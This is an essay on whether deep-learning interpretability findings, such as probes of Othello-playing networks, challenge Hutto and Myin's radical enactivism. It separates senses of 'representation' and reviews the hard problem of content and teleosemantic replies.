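# Radical enactivism and anti-representationalism in the light of deep learning

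## What radical enactivism denies and what is found inside neural networks

Radical enactivism is a position in the philosophy of mind that Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin set out in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and defended again in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017). They hold that basic mental activities, such as seeing, reaching for things or tracking another's gaze, involve no internal descriptions of the world that could be true or false. In their view, such descriptions arise only with public language and the social practices around it. Radical enactivism is a form of anti-representationalism, which explains much or all of cognition without internal representations. Findings from deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, seem to conflict with this view. Researchers report maps, models and representations of the world inside networks that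 nobody built to contain them.

One such report is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a grid and turn over the discs they trap. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from the sequence of earlier moves, without ever giving it a picture of the board. They could recover the position of the discs, with high accuracy, from the numbers inside the network. In some situations they could also change the network's next move by changing those numbers. They concluded that a model of the board had emerged in training.

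A radical enactivist can accept every measurement in that experiment and still deny that the network represents the board. Hutto and Myin's own examples are living creatures, but an exchange about birds shows how their view could be applied to a network. When they presented *Evolving Enactivism* on a philosophy blog, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson objected that he would call a map of New York City a representation, and that brains contain such maps. A young songbird hears an adult's song, may stay silent for months, then begins to babble and slowly matches its own song to the one it heard. If it goes deaf in the meantime, it never gets the song right. Thomson asked how anyone could explain this without a stored representation of the song. Myin answered that hearing the adult had changed the structure of the learner's brain, that the changes correspond systematically to the song and shape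 later learning, and that none of this requires content. He called it "specificity without specification", a phrase he credited to Ludger van Dijk. By the same reasoning, the internal states of the Othello network are specific to board positions without specifying that the board is in any position. Thomson replied that systematic covariation just is information, and that an internal map with the function of steering behaviour has all that a representation needs.

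### What a map has

Thomson's map helps define the terms. Suppose a tourist map shows a library two streets north of a railway station. The paper and ink are the vehicle, the physical thing that carries the content. The content is what the map conveys about the city, namely that the library is two streets north of the station, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. The accuracy condition is how the city must be for the map to be correct. If the council moves the library, the map misrepresents the city even though the paper hasn't changed. A coffee stain over the station, by contrast, damages the vehicle. Here, a representation means a vehicle together with its content.

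Many things correspond to the world without representing it in this sense. A tree's shadow moves with the time of day, so a person can tell the time by it, but the shadow makes no claim about the time that could be false. Thomson himself granted that covariation (a reliable correlation between two states of affairs) is not enough for representation on its own. Hutto and Myin use the word "content" only when a creature specifies, claims or states how things are, in a way that can be true or false.

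The content of a tourist map comes from conventions shared by the people who draw it and the people who use it. States of a brain or a neural network have no such users, so Steiner (2014), in *Enacting anti-representationalism*, defines the target of radical enactivism as a physical structure that does its work because it has "natural" content, which does not depend on social and linguistic practices.

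### Robots, governors and the varieties of anti-representationalism

Doubts about internal representations are older than Hutto and Myin's books, and some came from engineering. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that robots need no internal model of their surroundings, because the world can serve "as its own best model". His robots ran on layers of simple routines that linked sensors to motors. Such a robot avoids a wall by sensing it in the moment, without using a stored floor plan.

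In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that cognition resembles James Watt's centrifugal governor more than it resembles a digital computer. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed while the load and the steam pressure vary. The engine's flywheel drives a spindle that carries two weighted arms. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage closes the steam valve; when it slows, the arms sink and the valve opens. The arms and the engine's speed continuously affect each other, and differential equations describe the whole loop. A device that did the same job by calculation would instead repeat a sequence of steps: measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, work out how far to turn the valve, and turn it.

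William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the governor does contain a representation, because the angle of the arms represents the speed of the flywheel. Tonneau thinks the two men were probably using different conceptions of representation, and the same explanation fits much of the dispute over networks. The arm angle varies with the speed and moves the valve. People who think this is enough for representation will find representations in both the governor and the Othello network, but those who also require an accuracy condition will ask how an arm angle could misrepresent anything.

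In *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), Anthony Chemero thinks that representational accounts of embodied cognition are mistaken, but he declines to argue the point because he doubts that such arguments persuade anyone. He prefers to show, case by case, how much other tools explain, and he expects experiments to settle the question. In *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Raleigh uses the contrast between Chemero's method and Hutto and Myin's to distinguish a weak anti-representationalism from a strong one. The weak version holds that psychological explanations need not ascribe content to processes inside the head. The strong version, which Raleigh attributes to Hutto and Myin, holds that ascribing content to those processes is a confusion.

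Raleigh accepts only the weak version. His main example, which he takes from Daniel Dennett, is an electronic calculator. Suppose that its digits mean something only because people use calculators in arithmetic. Describing one part as carrying the one and another as remembering an earlier result can still be very useful in explaining how the device works. Raleigh sees no reason why content that derives from human practice should be less genuine than the content of a printed sentence. The example carries over easily to neural networks, which are also artefacts that people make and use, so a defender of content could try the same argument there.

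Steiner also distinguishes denying that mental representations exist from merely doing without them in scientific models. If an engineer can predict a deep network's behaviour better by talking of representations, that success counts against the claim that such talk is unnecessary. Someone who denies that the network's states have content can still agree that the talk is useful and treat it as a fiction.

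### What Hutto and Myin accept

Hutto and Myin deny only that basic cognition involves representation. Evan Thompson (2018), in his review of *Evolving Enactivism*, explains that basic cognition means every cognitive activity except those that involve public language and cultural symbol systems. This includes the cognition of bacteria, plants and animals, and much of adult human cognition, including simple forms of imagining and remembering.

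Here Hutto and Myin accept that a frog snapping at a fly is directed at the fly. They call this Ur-intentionality; a plainer name is target-directedness. Natural selection has tuned the frog to respond to flies, and they assume that correspondences between the animal's states and those of its surroundings explain why such responses succeed more often than chance. They deny that the frog's state also describes the target, whether as a fly, as food or as a small dark moving thing. The frog's response can fail by the standard of its biological function without being false. They also accept that things look and feel a certain way to an animal. Along with content, they reject the idea that the brain picks up information, stores it and later retrieves it.

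Hutto and Myin argue that content arises with practices of making claims, in which people answer to standards of correctness beyond themselves. Language users can then have thoughts that are true or false in the full sense. Correlation, structural likeness and biological function, they argue, cannot supply such standards on their own. Roberts, reviewing *Radicalizing Enactivism*, found it surprising that Hutto and Myin asked so much of rival theories and explained so little about how language does better. Thompson found in their second book "not so much a positive account as a proposal for an account".

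Steiner points out that the line between basic skills and skills with content is hard to draw. People acquire many of their basic skills inside social practices, so by Hutto and Myin's own standard those skills may have content. Language models raise a similar difficulty because they learn from human writing. The Othello network is a cleaner test, although Othello is itself a human practice.

Other enactivists think Hutto and Myin conceded too much to their opponents. Enactivism began with *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch described cognition as an organism "bringing forth" a world that is significant to it. Thompson objects that Hutto and Myin accept the representational theory of mind's definition of content. He thinks the way an object appears to an animal, given the animal's skills and needs, is already content, though no vehicle inside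 the animal carries it.

In *The enactive approach* (2021), Noë, who developed an enactive theory of perception, criticizes an inference by Hutto and Myin. As he reads them, they conclude that an animal's experience has no content because the animal has no contentful structures inside it. This follows only if whatever an animal experiences must be represented in its head, an assumption enactivists ought to reject. Noë also denies that language is at its core a system for representing things truly or falsely, so he would not accept Hutto and Myin's account of where content begins either.

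These disagreements affect how we should interpret a neural network. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Enactivism* describes how the original enactivists contrast living things, which produce and maintain themselves, with machines that run on instructions from outside. For them, a network is a poor candidate for a mind whatever researchers find inside it, though Thompson allows that an artificial agent may one day be autonomous in the required way. Hutto and Myin's argument against content depends instead on whether correlation, structure and function are enough to give a state an accuracy condition, and that question applies to networks as well as to frogs.

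### How researchers look inside a network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The input, here a sequence of moves, enters as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, combines the results and passes new lists to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every possible next move. The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. Training compares the scores with the move that actually came next and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this over a very large number of examples. No one programs in a description of the board or decides what any particular weight should do.

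An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every sequence of moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) follows the usual order. The researchers trained an eight-layer network on random legal moves, froze its weights, and then looked for the state of the board in its activations.

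The researchers used a probe, a small classifier or regression trained separately from the network. To train a probe, researchers run many games through the frozen network and record the activation after each move. Because they know the rules, they can also work out what was on each square at that point. They train the probe to predict this from the activation, then test it on games not used in its training. If the probe does well, the activation contains information about the board in a recoverable form.

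How much a probe's success shows depends on the kind of probe. A flexible probe may compute part of the answer itself, so many researchers prefer a linear probe, which can only weight the network's activations and add them up. The result also depends on the labels the probe is trained to predict. In the first Othello experiment, linear probes gave poor results. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traces this to the labels, because the earlier probes were trained to distinguish black from white, while the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the standpoint of the player to move.

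A probe can accurately recover information that the network does not use, just as the warmth of an engine's casing can show how hard the engine is working without helping to drive it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers deliberately change the activations, which is called an intervention. They pause the calculation partway, alter the activations so that the probe would now give a white disc where there was a black one, and let the remaining layers run. If the network then favours moves that are legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one, the altered activations were helping to produce its moves.

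### Three claims

The statement that a network "has a model of the world" can run together three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. The network contains structured internal states, which vary systematically with features of some domain.
2. Those states cause the network's behaviour.
3. Those states have content, so that they can be accurate or inaccurate.

Probes test the claim about structure, and for Othello the evidence is now strong. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. The evidence for the claim about causes comes from interventions. It is good but narrower, since each intervention tests particular changes in particular situations.

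Even together, mapping a network's internal states to external ones and intervening on them do not show that the internal states have content without a further premise about what content is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a mapping does not show that a model represents an external state of affairs, because models with similar internal geometries may be sensitive to different properties of the input. Interventions can partly answer this worry by showing which differences affect the output. But Watt's governor has a state that varies with engine speed and controls the valve, and philosophers still disagree about whether that state represents anything.

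*Representation in large language models* (2025) defines representations as internal proxies for features of the environment, which a system forms and processes over time to work out what to do. On this account, reflexes and tight feedback loops can work without them. The Othello network's internal board is a strong candidate for a representation by that definition. Hutto and Myin could grant that the network has such a proxy and still ask what makes it accurate or inaccurate, as opposed to helpful or unhelpful in predicting moves.

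The findings therefore challenge some anti-representationalists more than others. Structural correspondence and causal influence are enough to challenge anyone who extends Brooks's advice from robots to intelligent behaviour in general, since training produced something very like an internal model although no one had asked for one. Brooks himself has a partial defence, because the network has no board in front of it to consult. Hutto and Myin allowed for both from the start, so only an argument for accuracy conditions would challenge their view.

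## What "representation" means in machine learning and in philosophy

Machine-learning researchers and philosophers both speak of representations inside neural networks, but they often mean different things. In machine learning, where the term is everyday vocabulary, a representation is a re-encoding of the data that makes the task easier. A well-known 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues, quoted in Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), defined deep learning as "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation". The phrase distinguished deep learning from earlier practice, in which engineers decided by hand which features of an image a program should measure. A deep network learns what to measure during training. In an image classifier, for example, early layers may respond to edges and later layers to parts of objects.

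Researchers then began to name what particular encodings stood for. *MindCraft* (2025), a paper on how concepts take shape in deep models, traces this history from the word embeddings of 2013, which are lists of numbers that capture relations of meaning and grammar between words. By 2018 researchers were reporting units inside a network that tracked the sentiment of a text. "Representation engineering" followed in 2023, in which researchers extract the direction for a concept from a network's activations and then alter it. The word "representation" now covers both a bare list of numbers and what researchers describe as the network's concept of honesty or danger.

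### Four senses of the word

Suppose a language model processes a passage, and a middle layer produces an activation of a few thousand numbers. Researchers find a direction in these activations that tracks whether the text is in French. In practice, the direction is the set of weights in a linear probe, which scores each passage by taking a weighted sum of its activation. French passages score high and passages in other languages score low. Whether the model represents the passage as French depends on which of four senses of "representation" is meant.

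In the activation sense, any activation between input and output is a representation of the input. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses the word this way, introducing a representation as the result of a deterministic function of a text. Running the model on the French passage is enough to show that the passage has a representation in this sense, even if the model's weights are random. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a similarly broad usage, on which a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They point out that this usage leaves no room for misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of a cup, even though their visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's.

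The decoding sense asks for a particular property, here the language of the text, to be recoverable from the activation. One measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If L is the language of the passage and S is the score, then

I(L; S) = H(L) − H(L | S)

where H(L) is the uncertainty about the language before anyone looks at the score and H(L | S) is what remains afterwards. If half the passages are French, H(L) is one bit, and a score that always separates French from the rest supplies the whole bit. But the text itself already contained that bit, and no later calculation can add to it. What the layers can do, as Baker and colleagues explain, is put the information into a form that a simple decoder can read. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but only further processing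 makes it easy to extract.

A simple probe that works on new passages is therefore evidence of representation in the decoding sense. Researchers also need controls. If all the French passages are about Paris, the probe may be detecting the topic rather than the language, so it should also classify French recipes and English guidebooks to Paris correctly. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) warns that pitfalls in probing can lead to premature claims. Its title contains both senses, since "representation" refers to something already present and "capture X" refers to whether X can be decoded from it.

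In the use sense, the network's later processing must also depend on the score. Researchers could test this by lowering the score while the model reads a French passage and checking whether the model continues in English on the same subject. *Representation in large language models* gives a demanding version of this sense. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. The behaviour has to be robust but need not succeed, just as a walker who always holds a map the wrong way round still has a map despite reliably getting lost.

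Hutto and Myin are concerned with representation in the content sense, which requires that a state can be wrong. Suppose an English menu full of names like "bœuf bourguignon" and "crème brûlée" scores high on the French direction, and the model continues it in French. The state is false if its content is "this text is French", but accurate if its content is "this text has many French words", in which case the error lies in how later layers use it. Further probes and interventions alone could not rule out a third description, on which the state has causes and effects but no content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a version of this difficulty, which he called the disjunction problem. If both dogs and badly lit horses trigger a state, it may be about dogs and sometimes mistaken, or about dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and never mistaken. To show that the French direction has content, researchers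 therefore need a reason to treat one description as the standard, and many philosophers look for that reason in the state's function.

### The equivocation argument

With these senses in hand, it is easy to see what is wrong with a tempting argument:

1. Neural networks learn representations.
2. Anti-representationalists deny that such systems have representations.
3. Therefore anti-representationalism is false.

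People usually support the opening premise by noting that networks have activations from which researchers can decode properties. Hutto and Myin deny that anything outside social and linguistic practices has states with accuracy conditions. Their denial is compatible with the existence of decodable activations, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument is stronger against anyone who extends Brooks's advice to all intelligent behaviour, because they deny that there are representations in the use sense.

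The word "feature" can lead to the same mistake. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use it for a component of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input. "The model has a French feature" may therefore describe a vehicle or a content, and readers can take evidence for the vehicle as evidence for the content without noticing.

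To repair the argument, its defender needs a premise that connects the senses of "representation". One such premise is that if a system uses a state because it carries information about a property, the state can be accurate or inaccurate about that property. Not everyone would accept this premise. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, lists information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation as separate criteria, so a researcher who has established the first two must still establish the third.

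*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a network can meet all three. Its example is a network whose task depends on sameness, such as whether two faces show the same expression. A simpler causal model of the task has a variable for sameness, and part of the network plays that variable's causal role. When this part treats two different inputs as the same and the network gives the wrong label, it is natural, according to the paper, to say that the network misrepresents them. However, the paper's case for this content assumes that the network's inputs and output already have content. A radical enactivist will reply that they have it only because people chose the faces and decided what the labels mean.

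Baker and colleagues allow for misrepresentation in a similar way. A brain area might respond equally to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. In terms of the information it carries, the area detects faces-or-outlets without error. It makes mistakes only once a researcher assumes that its task is to find other people. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that thinking in terms of useful and decodable information gives no way to settle which description of the task is right. The researcher again supplies the standard of correctness, unless the system's own history can supply one.

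The repaired argument is valid, but Hutto and Myin reject one of its premises. That premise also implies that the arms of Watt's governor can misrepresent the engine's speed. Bechtel might accept this, but others will take it as a reason to doubt the premise.

### How brain and psychological scientists use the word

The word "representation" is also used loosely outside machine learning. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the word, without asking them to define it. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Participants read short accounts of experiments in which a neuron or brain area responded to pictures such as faces. They rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the activity represented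 the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, processed it or responded to it.

The scientists readily agreed that the brain activity responded to the stimulus, processed it and carried information about it. Their average answer on whether it represented the stimulus was "neither agree nor disagree", and the answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Yet when asked whether cognition involves representations, a very large majority in each discipline said yes.

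Favela and Machery also varied whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole area, which made almost no difference. Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when an area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but the effect was not significant for neuroscientists. Evidence that a wider network used the response had no detectable effect on participants' willingness to say "represents". In the final case, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the statement that the area had misrepresented the house, while philosophers were less reluctant to accept it.

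Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise, and that scientists should perhaps reform it or give it up. Their last result fits the idea that many scientists don't have accuracy conditions in mind when they speak of representations, but it is weak evidence on its own, because a participant could dismiss a single stray response as noise. They also excluded computer scientists from recruitment, so the survey gives no direct evidence about machine learning.

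Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, accepts its findings but not its conclusion. The survey asked scientists to sort brain activity into representations and non-representations, and he argues that a concept can be useful without sorting anything. Engineers, for example, model traffic with the mathematics of fluids. If they hesitated when a survey asked whether traffic is a fluid, that would reveal little about how well their models work.

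Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a neuroscience conference in 2024. They asked whether the visitors thought of representations in terms of information, usability or actual use, and which of these the visitors' own publications relied on. Some visitors held a more demanding idea of representation than their publications used, and none held a less demanding one. The sample was small and self-selected, but the answers suggest that some researchers expect more of a representation than their published evidence shows.

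### Whether the looser usage is harmless

Machine-learning researchers can reply that "representation" is a legitimate technical term in their field. Physicists use "work" without implying effort, and an engineer can compare two representations for compactness or ease of decoding without a theory of content. Landau and Keren agree that the engineering sense is "well motivated and useful". Vilarroya (2017) similarly observed in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* that the lack of an agreed definition had not hindered neuroscience research.

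Researchers sometimes establish representations in a loose sense but draw conclusions that need a stricter one. Landau and Keren's example is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues. Huh and colleagues gave two models the same inputs and measured, within each model, how similar the activations were for every pair of inputs. Larger and better models increasingly agreed on which inputs belong close together, even when one model handled text and the other images. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models were converging because a single reality lies behind all their data. Landau and Keren object that a similar arrangement of inputs in two models doesn't settle what either model's states are about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance agreement. Correcting for this removed many of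 the reported effects, though some agreement remained at a more local level.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) goes further, using results from probing and intervention to support the hypothesis that a language model's activations refer to objects and have truth conditions. The paper sets out the theories of representation that are supposed to connect this evidence to the conclusion, so its argument does not simply equivocate between senses of "representation". But the conclusion depends on those theories, which Hutto and Myin dispute. Baker and colleagues caution that a system could have representations in all the senses they describe and still lack beliefs or understanding.

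Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, offers a way to keep the engineering usage while blocking the inference. Wu calls activations and embeddings "statistical encodings", which compress regularities in the training data, and accepts that people may reasonably call them representations. For a state to be a "content-manipulable representation", it must also stand for something, the system must use it in a way that depends on what it stands for, and it must be able to be wrong by a standard within the system's own organization, not just by an observer's standard. Training clearly produces statistical encodings, but whether it also produces states with content is the question in dispute, so neither side can assume an answer.

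More broadly, Wu claims that none of the main theories explains how a physical system first comes to have content. Theories based on biological function, for example, start with mechanisms whose states already guide behaviour. In Wu's view, to explain how such mechanisms arose, these theories must assume an earlier system that was already organized to represent, and so on without end. Wu finds the same gap in radical enactivism, at the point where creatures without content begin to have thoughts with content. A defender of functional theories could reply that purely causal guidance came first. A hormone steers a plant's shoot towards the light, for instance, and biologists can explain how this evolved without supposing that anything in the plant had content.

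For language models, Wu proposes looking at tasks in which following the content and following statistical patterns would lead to different responses. A system that uses content should do better on these tasks than one that relies on the patterns alone. Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models were sensitive to superficial wording and order, or did worse when a problem went against common-sense associations. Wu doesn't present these results as proof that the models lack content, and they would be poor proof, because the models are now old and people also reason less well when a valid argument leads to a conclusion they find hard to believe.

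## The hard problem of content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin argue that no one has explained how a state of a basic mind could be true or false of anything. They call this the hard problem of content, echoing David Chalmers's "hard problem" of explaining why physical processes come with conscious experience. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A naturalistic theory of content may use only resources that science already accepts, and it may not assume content at the start.
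2. The only information such a theory can find in basic minds is covariation.
3. Covariation does not amount to truth, reference or accuracy.
4. Naturalistic theories therefore leave content in basic minds unexplained.

*The given and the hard problem of content* (Salis, 2022) takes its standard of naturalism from the philosopher Michael Wheeler. Under his "Muggle constraint", named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels, an explanation may appeal only to things that are "wholly nonmagical". A theory of content must also avoid circularity. For example, it can't explain why a brain state is accurate by appealing to the accuracy of the message it carries.

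According to Hutto and Myin, one thing's being F carries information about another thing's being H if and only if the two "covary lawfully, or reliably enough". Suppose that trees of a certain kind add one growth ring a year. The number of rings then varies reliably with age, so a trunk's having forty rings carries information about the tree's being forty years old. If a drought stops one tree's growth for a year, it reaches forty with only thirty-nine rings. A forester who counts the rings and reports an age of thirty-nine has said something false, but the rings themselves are not a report, so they can't be false. Hutto and Myin use tree rings to make this point, and they think the same is true of a state inside an animal that reliably corresponds to something outside it.

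### Why covariation is not enough

Many opponents of radical enactivism agree that covariation is not enough for content. In *The Hard Problem of Content*, Miłkowski (2015) gives the formal reason that covariation is symmetrical, while representation need not be. A tree's age covaries with its rings, and its rings covary with its age. But a photograph of a tree represents the tree without the tree representing the photograph.

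Mohan Matthen, in his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, gives a reason from logic. Suppose Sally believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off. We expect her to conclude that the match is off. But if we know only that one state of her brain covaries with rain and another with the truth of the conditional, we cannot infer whether the two will together produce a third state.

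Salis traces the point back to Wilfrid Sellars, who in 1956 attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that perceptual episodes can justify knowledge without the help of concepts. Salis illustrates the attack with examples in the style of Robert Brandom, a follower of Sellars. A piece of iron reliably rusts in wet environments and not in dry ones, but it has no concept of being wet. A parrot can learn to squawk "that's red" at red things without understanding that anything follows from it, such as that the thing is coloured. For Sellars, perceptual knowledge requires the ability to give reasons, which requires a language.

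But Sellars was mainly concerned with knowledge, and a state might be accurate without being knowledge. Salis therefore adds an argument from Sellars's later work: we can always reclassify what we perceive, so correlation alone cannot determine how a state categorizes the thing it correlates with.

### Whether covariation is all there is

Miłkowski mainly objects to the claim that naturalistic theories can draw only on covariation. He says that few philosophers who try to explain content in natural terms ever thought covariation was enough, and he describes two further kinds of information. One is structural similarity, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among external things, so that a system can reason about things it isn't sensing.

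The other is control information, the difference a signal makes to what its receiver is ready to do. Miłkowski takes the idea from the cybernetics pioneer Donald MacKay. A lamp on a stereo can only be on or off, but seeing it go out may change how someone reasons and acts in many ways. A computer display has far more possible states, yet it makes no difference to a blind person without a screen reader. How much control information a signal has therefore depends on its receiver. The interventions on the Othello network tested for something similar.

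However, Miłkowski agrees that covariation, structural similarity and control do not constitute content. His reason is that a relation holds only between things that exist. A householder cannot collide with a burglar who isn't there, but can fear one. If content were only a relation between a state and its target, a state could not falsely represent a target that doesn't exist. A theory of content needs something else to allow for error, and Miłkowski thinks biological function can do this.

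Matthen argues that content depends on how the whole system is organized. He thinks Hutto and Myin are wrong to infer that representational states must carry a "meatier" kind of information than covariation. In his view, states that carry ordinary information have content if the system handles them in ways that respect the logic of that information. For instance, one brain area might detect circles, lines and ovals, while another becomes active only when these shapes line up as a face. A radical enactivist could reply that "the logic of the information" is already a semantic notion, since one state simply causes another, and the step looks like an inference only to someone who has already assigned contents to both. But if one assignment makes sense of a great many such steps, it is hard to dismiss it as an observer's arbitrary choice.

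Miłkowski also argues that the demand to explain content in naturalistic terms, without assuming it, applies only to theories of content. A psychologist can use content to explain behaviour without first explaining content, just as a scientist can rely on measurements without first explaining what makes measurement objective. This is a good defence of ordinary psychology, but it doesn't help philosophers who set out to explain content.

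### The frog, the fly and biological function

The best-known attempts to explain content through function are those of Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan. Their approach is called teleosemantics, from the Greek *telos*, meaning a purpose or end. The standard example is a frog catching a fly, and a simple version goes like this:

1. Certain cells in the frog's visual system fire when something small and dark moves across its view.
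2. When the cells fire, the frog flicks out its tongue.
3. Where the frog's ancestors lived, most small, dark, moving things were flies. Frogs with this wiring ate more and left more offspring, so the wiring spread.
4. The cells' firing therefore has the function of indicating flies, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood.
5. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past the frog, the cells fire although there is no fly, so they misrepresent what is there.

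In Dretske's 1986 formula, slightly simplified, d's being G means that w is F when d has the function of indicating the condition of w, and does this partly by being G when w is F. In the frog, d is the group of cells, G is firing, w is the space in front of the frog, and F is containing a fly. Miłkowski stresses that indication itself cannot be false. If there is no fly, the cells do not indicate one. But they can still have the function of indicating flies, which is how Dretske allows for error.

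Millikan starts instead with the mechanism that uses the signal. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was within reach, so the presence of food is the condition under which the signal helps the snapping mechanism do its job. On her view, the signal can be a poor indicator of food, provided it led to food often enough for selection to favour it.

Selection also need not take generations. In the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out that Dretske relied on learning instead. On Dretske's account, if an animal learns to use an internal state to control its movements because that state covaried with some property, the state comes to represent the property. A defender of content could say the same of states that a neural network acquires in training.

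### What selection leaves open

Hutto and Myin think teleosemantics is the best naturalistic theory available, but they make two main objections to it. The first is that selection explains what the frog's response is directed at, but not under what description. The things that fed the frog's ancestors were at once flies, food and small, dark, moving things. Thompson cites Jerry Fodor's remark, which Hutto and Myin rely on here, that Darwin cares how many flies you eat, "but not what description you eat them under". The pellet then raises Fodor's disjunction problem, since the frog's state is accurate if it means "small, dark, moving thing" and false if it means "food".

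One reply, which Hutto and Myin attribute to Goode and Griffiths (1995), is that the descriptions are complementary, so the frog's state could represent its target as small, dark, moving, nutritious and a fly. Hutto and Myin are willing to suppose that this works, but they say that content fixed by the past cannot help cause what the frog does now. Such content may help explain why frogs have the mechanism, but not how the mechanism works.

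Hutto had made a similar objection to Dretske in 1999. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, so it is unclear which of the two the signal has the function of indicating. Buckner replied that Dretske picks the most specific information, here that the figure is a square. Dretske accepts that a simple concept cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together by natural law. Buckner saw little harm in this, because he knew of no case in cognitive science that required such a distinction.

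Some indeterminacy does seem harmless, since coarse content is still content. The pellet case is harder to dismiss, because whether the representation is correct depends on which of the possible contents it has.

The second objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the description. Hutto and Myin say that biological norms are not norms of truth. A heart that stops beating has failed, but it has not misrepresented anything. They support this with Tyler Burge's argument that natural selection favours what is useful, whether or not it is accurate. For example, a rabbit that runs at every rustle in the grass wastes a little energy on each false alarm, but it may die if it misses a fox. Selection can therefore favour running at every rustle even if most of the alarms are false.

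Millikan's answer is that the alarm survived because it helped on the few occasions when there was a fox, so the presence of a fox is the condition that makes it accurate, even if it is usually inaccurate. Hutto and Myin can reply that this is a condition for running to be useful, and ask why anyone should call it truth. Miłkowski mentions a theory by Mark Bickhard that directly connects truth to successful action. It holds that the most basic representations indicate that an action would succeed in certain circumstances, and they are wrong if it would not.

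Whether teleosemantics solves the hard problem therefore depends largely on whether "this action would succeed here" counts as something a state can be right or wrong about. Miłkowski thinks Dretske solved the problem in principle, though he admits that Dretske's account has other faults, such as an imprecise early notion of function. Hutto and Myin keep the evolutionary story but drop the claim that it yields content. They call the resulting theory of target-directedness teleosemiotics.

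Piccinini thinks part of this dispute is merely verbal. He suggests that if Hutto and Myin reserve "representation" for what language has, cognitive scientists can call their own posits "schmepresentations" and continue their work. Hutto argued in the comments that the difference is not trivial, because if Dretske or Millikan is right, then he and Myin are wrong about the properties of cognition.

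Salis comes closer to a compromise by returning to Sellars, who distinguished "signifying", which belongs to language, from "picturing", an organism's mapping of its surroundings. Salis suspects that cognitive scientists have used one word for both. He proposes that the frog's state pictures the fly under natural norms, while a sentence about the fly is subject to social norms. Hutto and Myin could accept most of this, but someone who thinks such a picture can be inaccurate still has a substantive disagreement with them.

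### The double-standards objection

Critics also ask why the problem should be hard for minds but not for language. Miłkowski rules out the view that nothing is ever true or false, since no one could put it forward as true. Hutto and Myin agree and accept that sentences have content. But Miłkowski points out that philosophers don't have a complete natural account of truth for English either. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages in 1933, but he repeatedly stressed that his definition does not work for natural languages.

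We can at least state truth conditions for simple English sentences, such as that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Miłkowski thinks the study of early vision is in a similar position. Researchers assume that visual states can be accurate, and their models can partly explain how some organisms achieve this. He concludes that, to be consistent, Hutto and Myin should either accept that both sentences and visual states have content or deny that either does. Piccinini likewise says that their argument "proves too much".

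Hutto and Myin reply that a problem can be hard for a theory with few resources and easier for one with more. In their account of language, content comes from practices of making claims. The account draws on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology, and social neuroscience. They call their approach "relaxed" naturalism because it does not try to reduce everything to the terms of one basic science. They also deny that their account of language is circular. Social practices require cognition, but in their view cognition can be directed at things without having content.

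This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also makes the opening premise less demanding. If anthropology can count as a naturalistic resource without reducing social norms to biology, a defender of content can ask why perceptual psychology cannot count as one without reducing its standards of accuracy. Salis observes that the Muggle constraint rules out very little, since social practices are not mysterious. Hutto and Myin still need to explain why relaxed naturalism allows standards of truth in conversation but not in vision, and until they do, the gap that reviewers found in their account of language remains open.

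### Unexplained or absent

If teleosemantics fails, no current theory of this kind explains content in basic minds, but basic minds may still have content. Biologists, for example, used the idea of a gene to explain heredity for decades before they knew what genes were made of.

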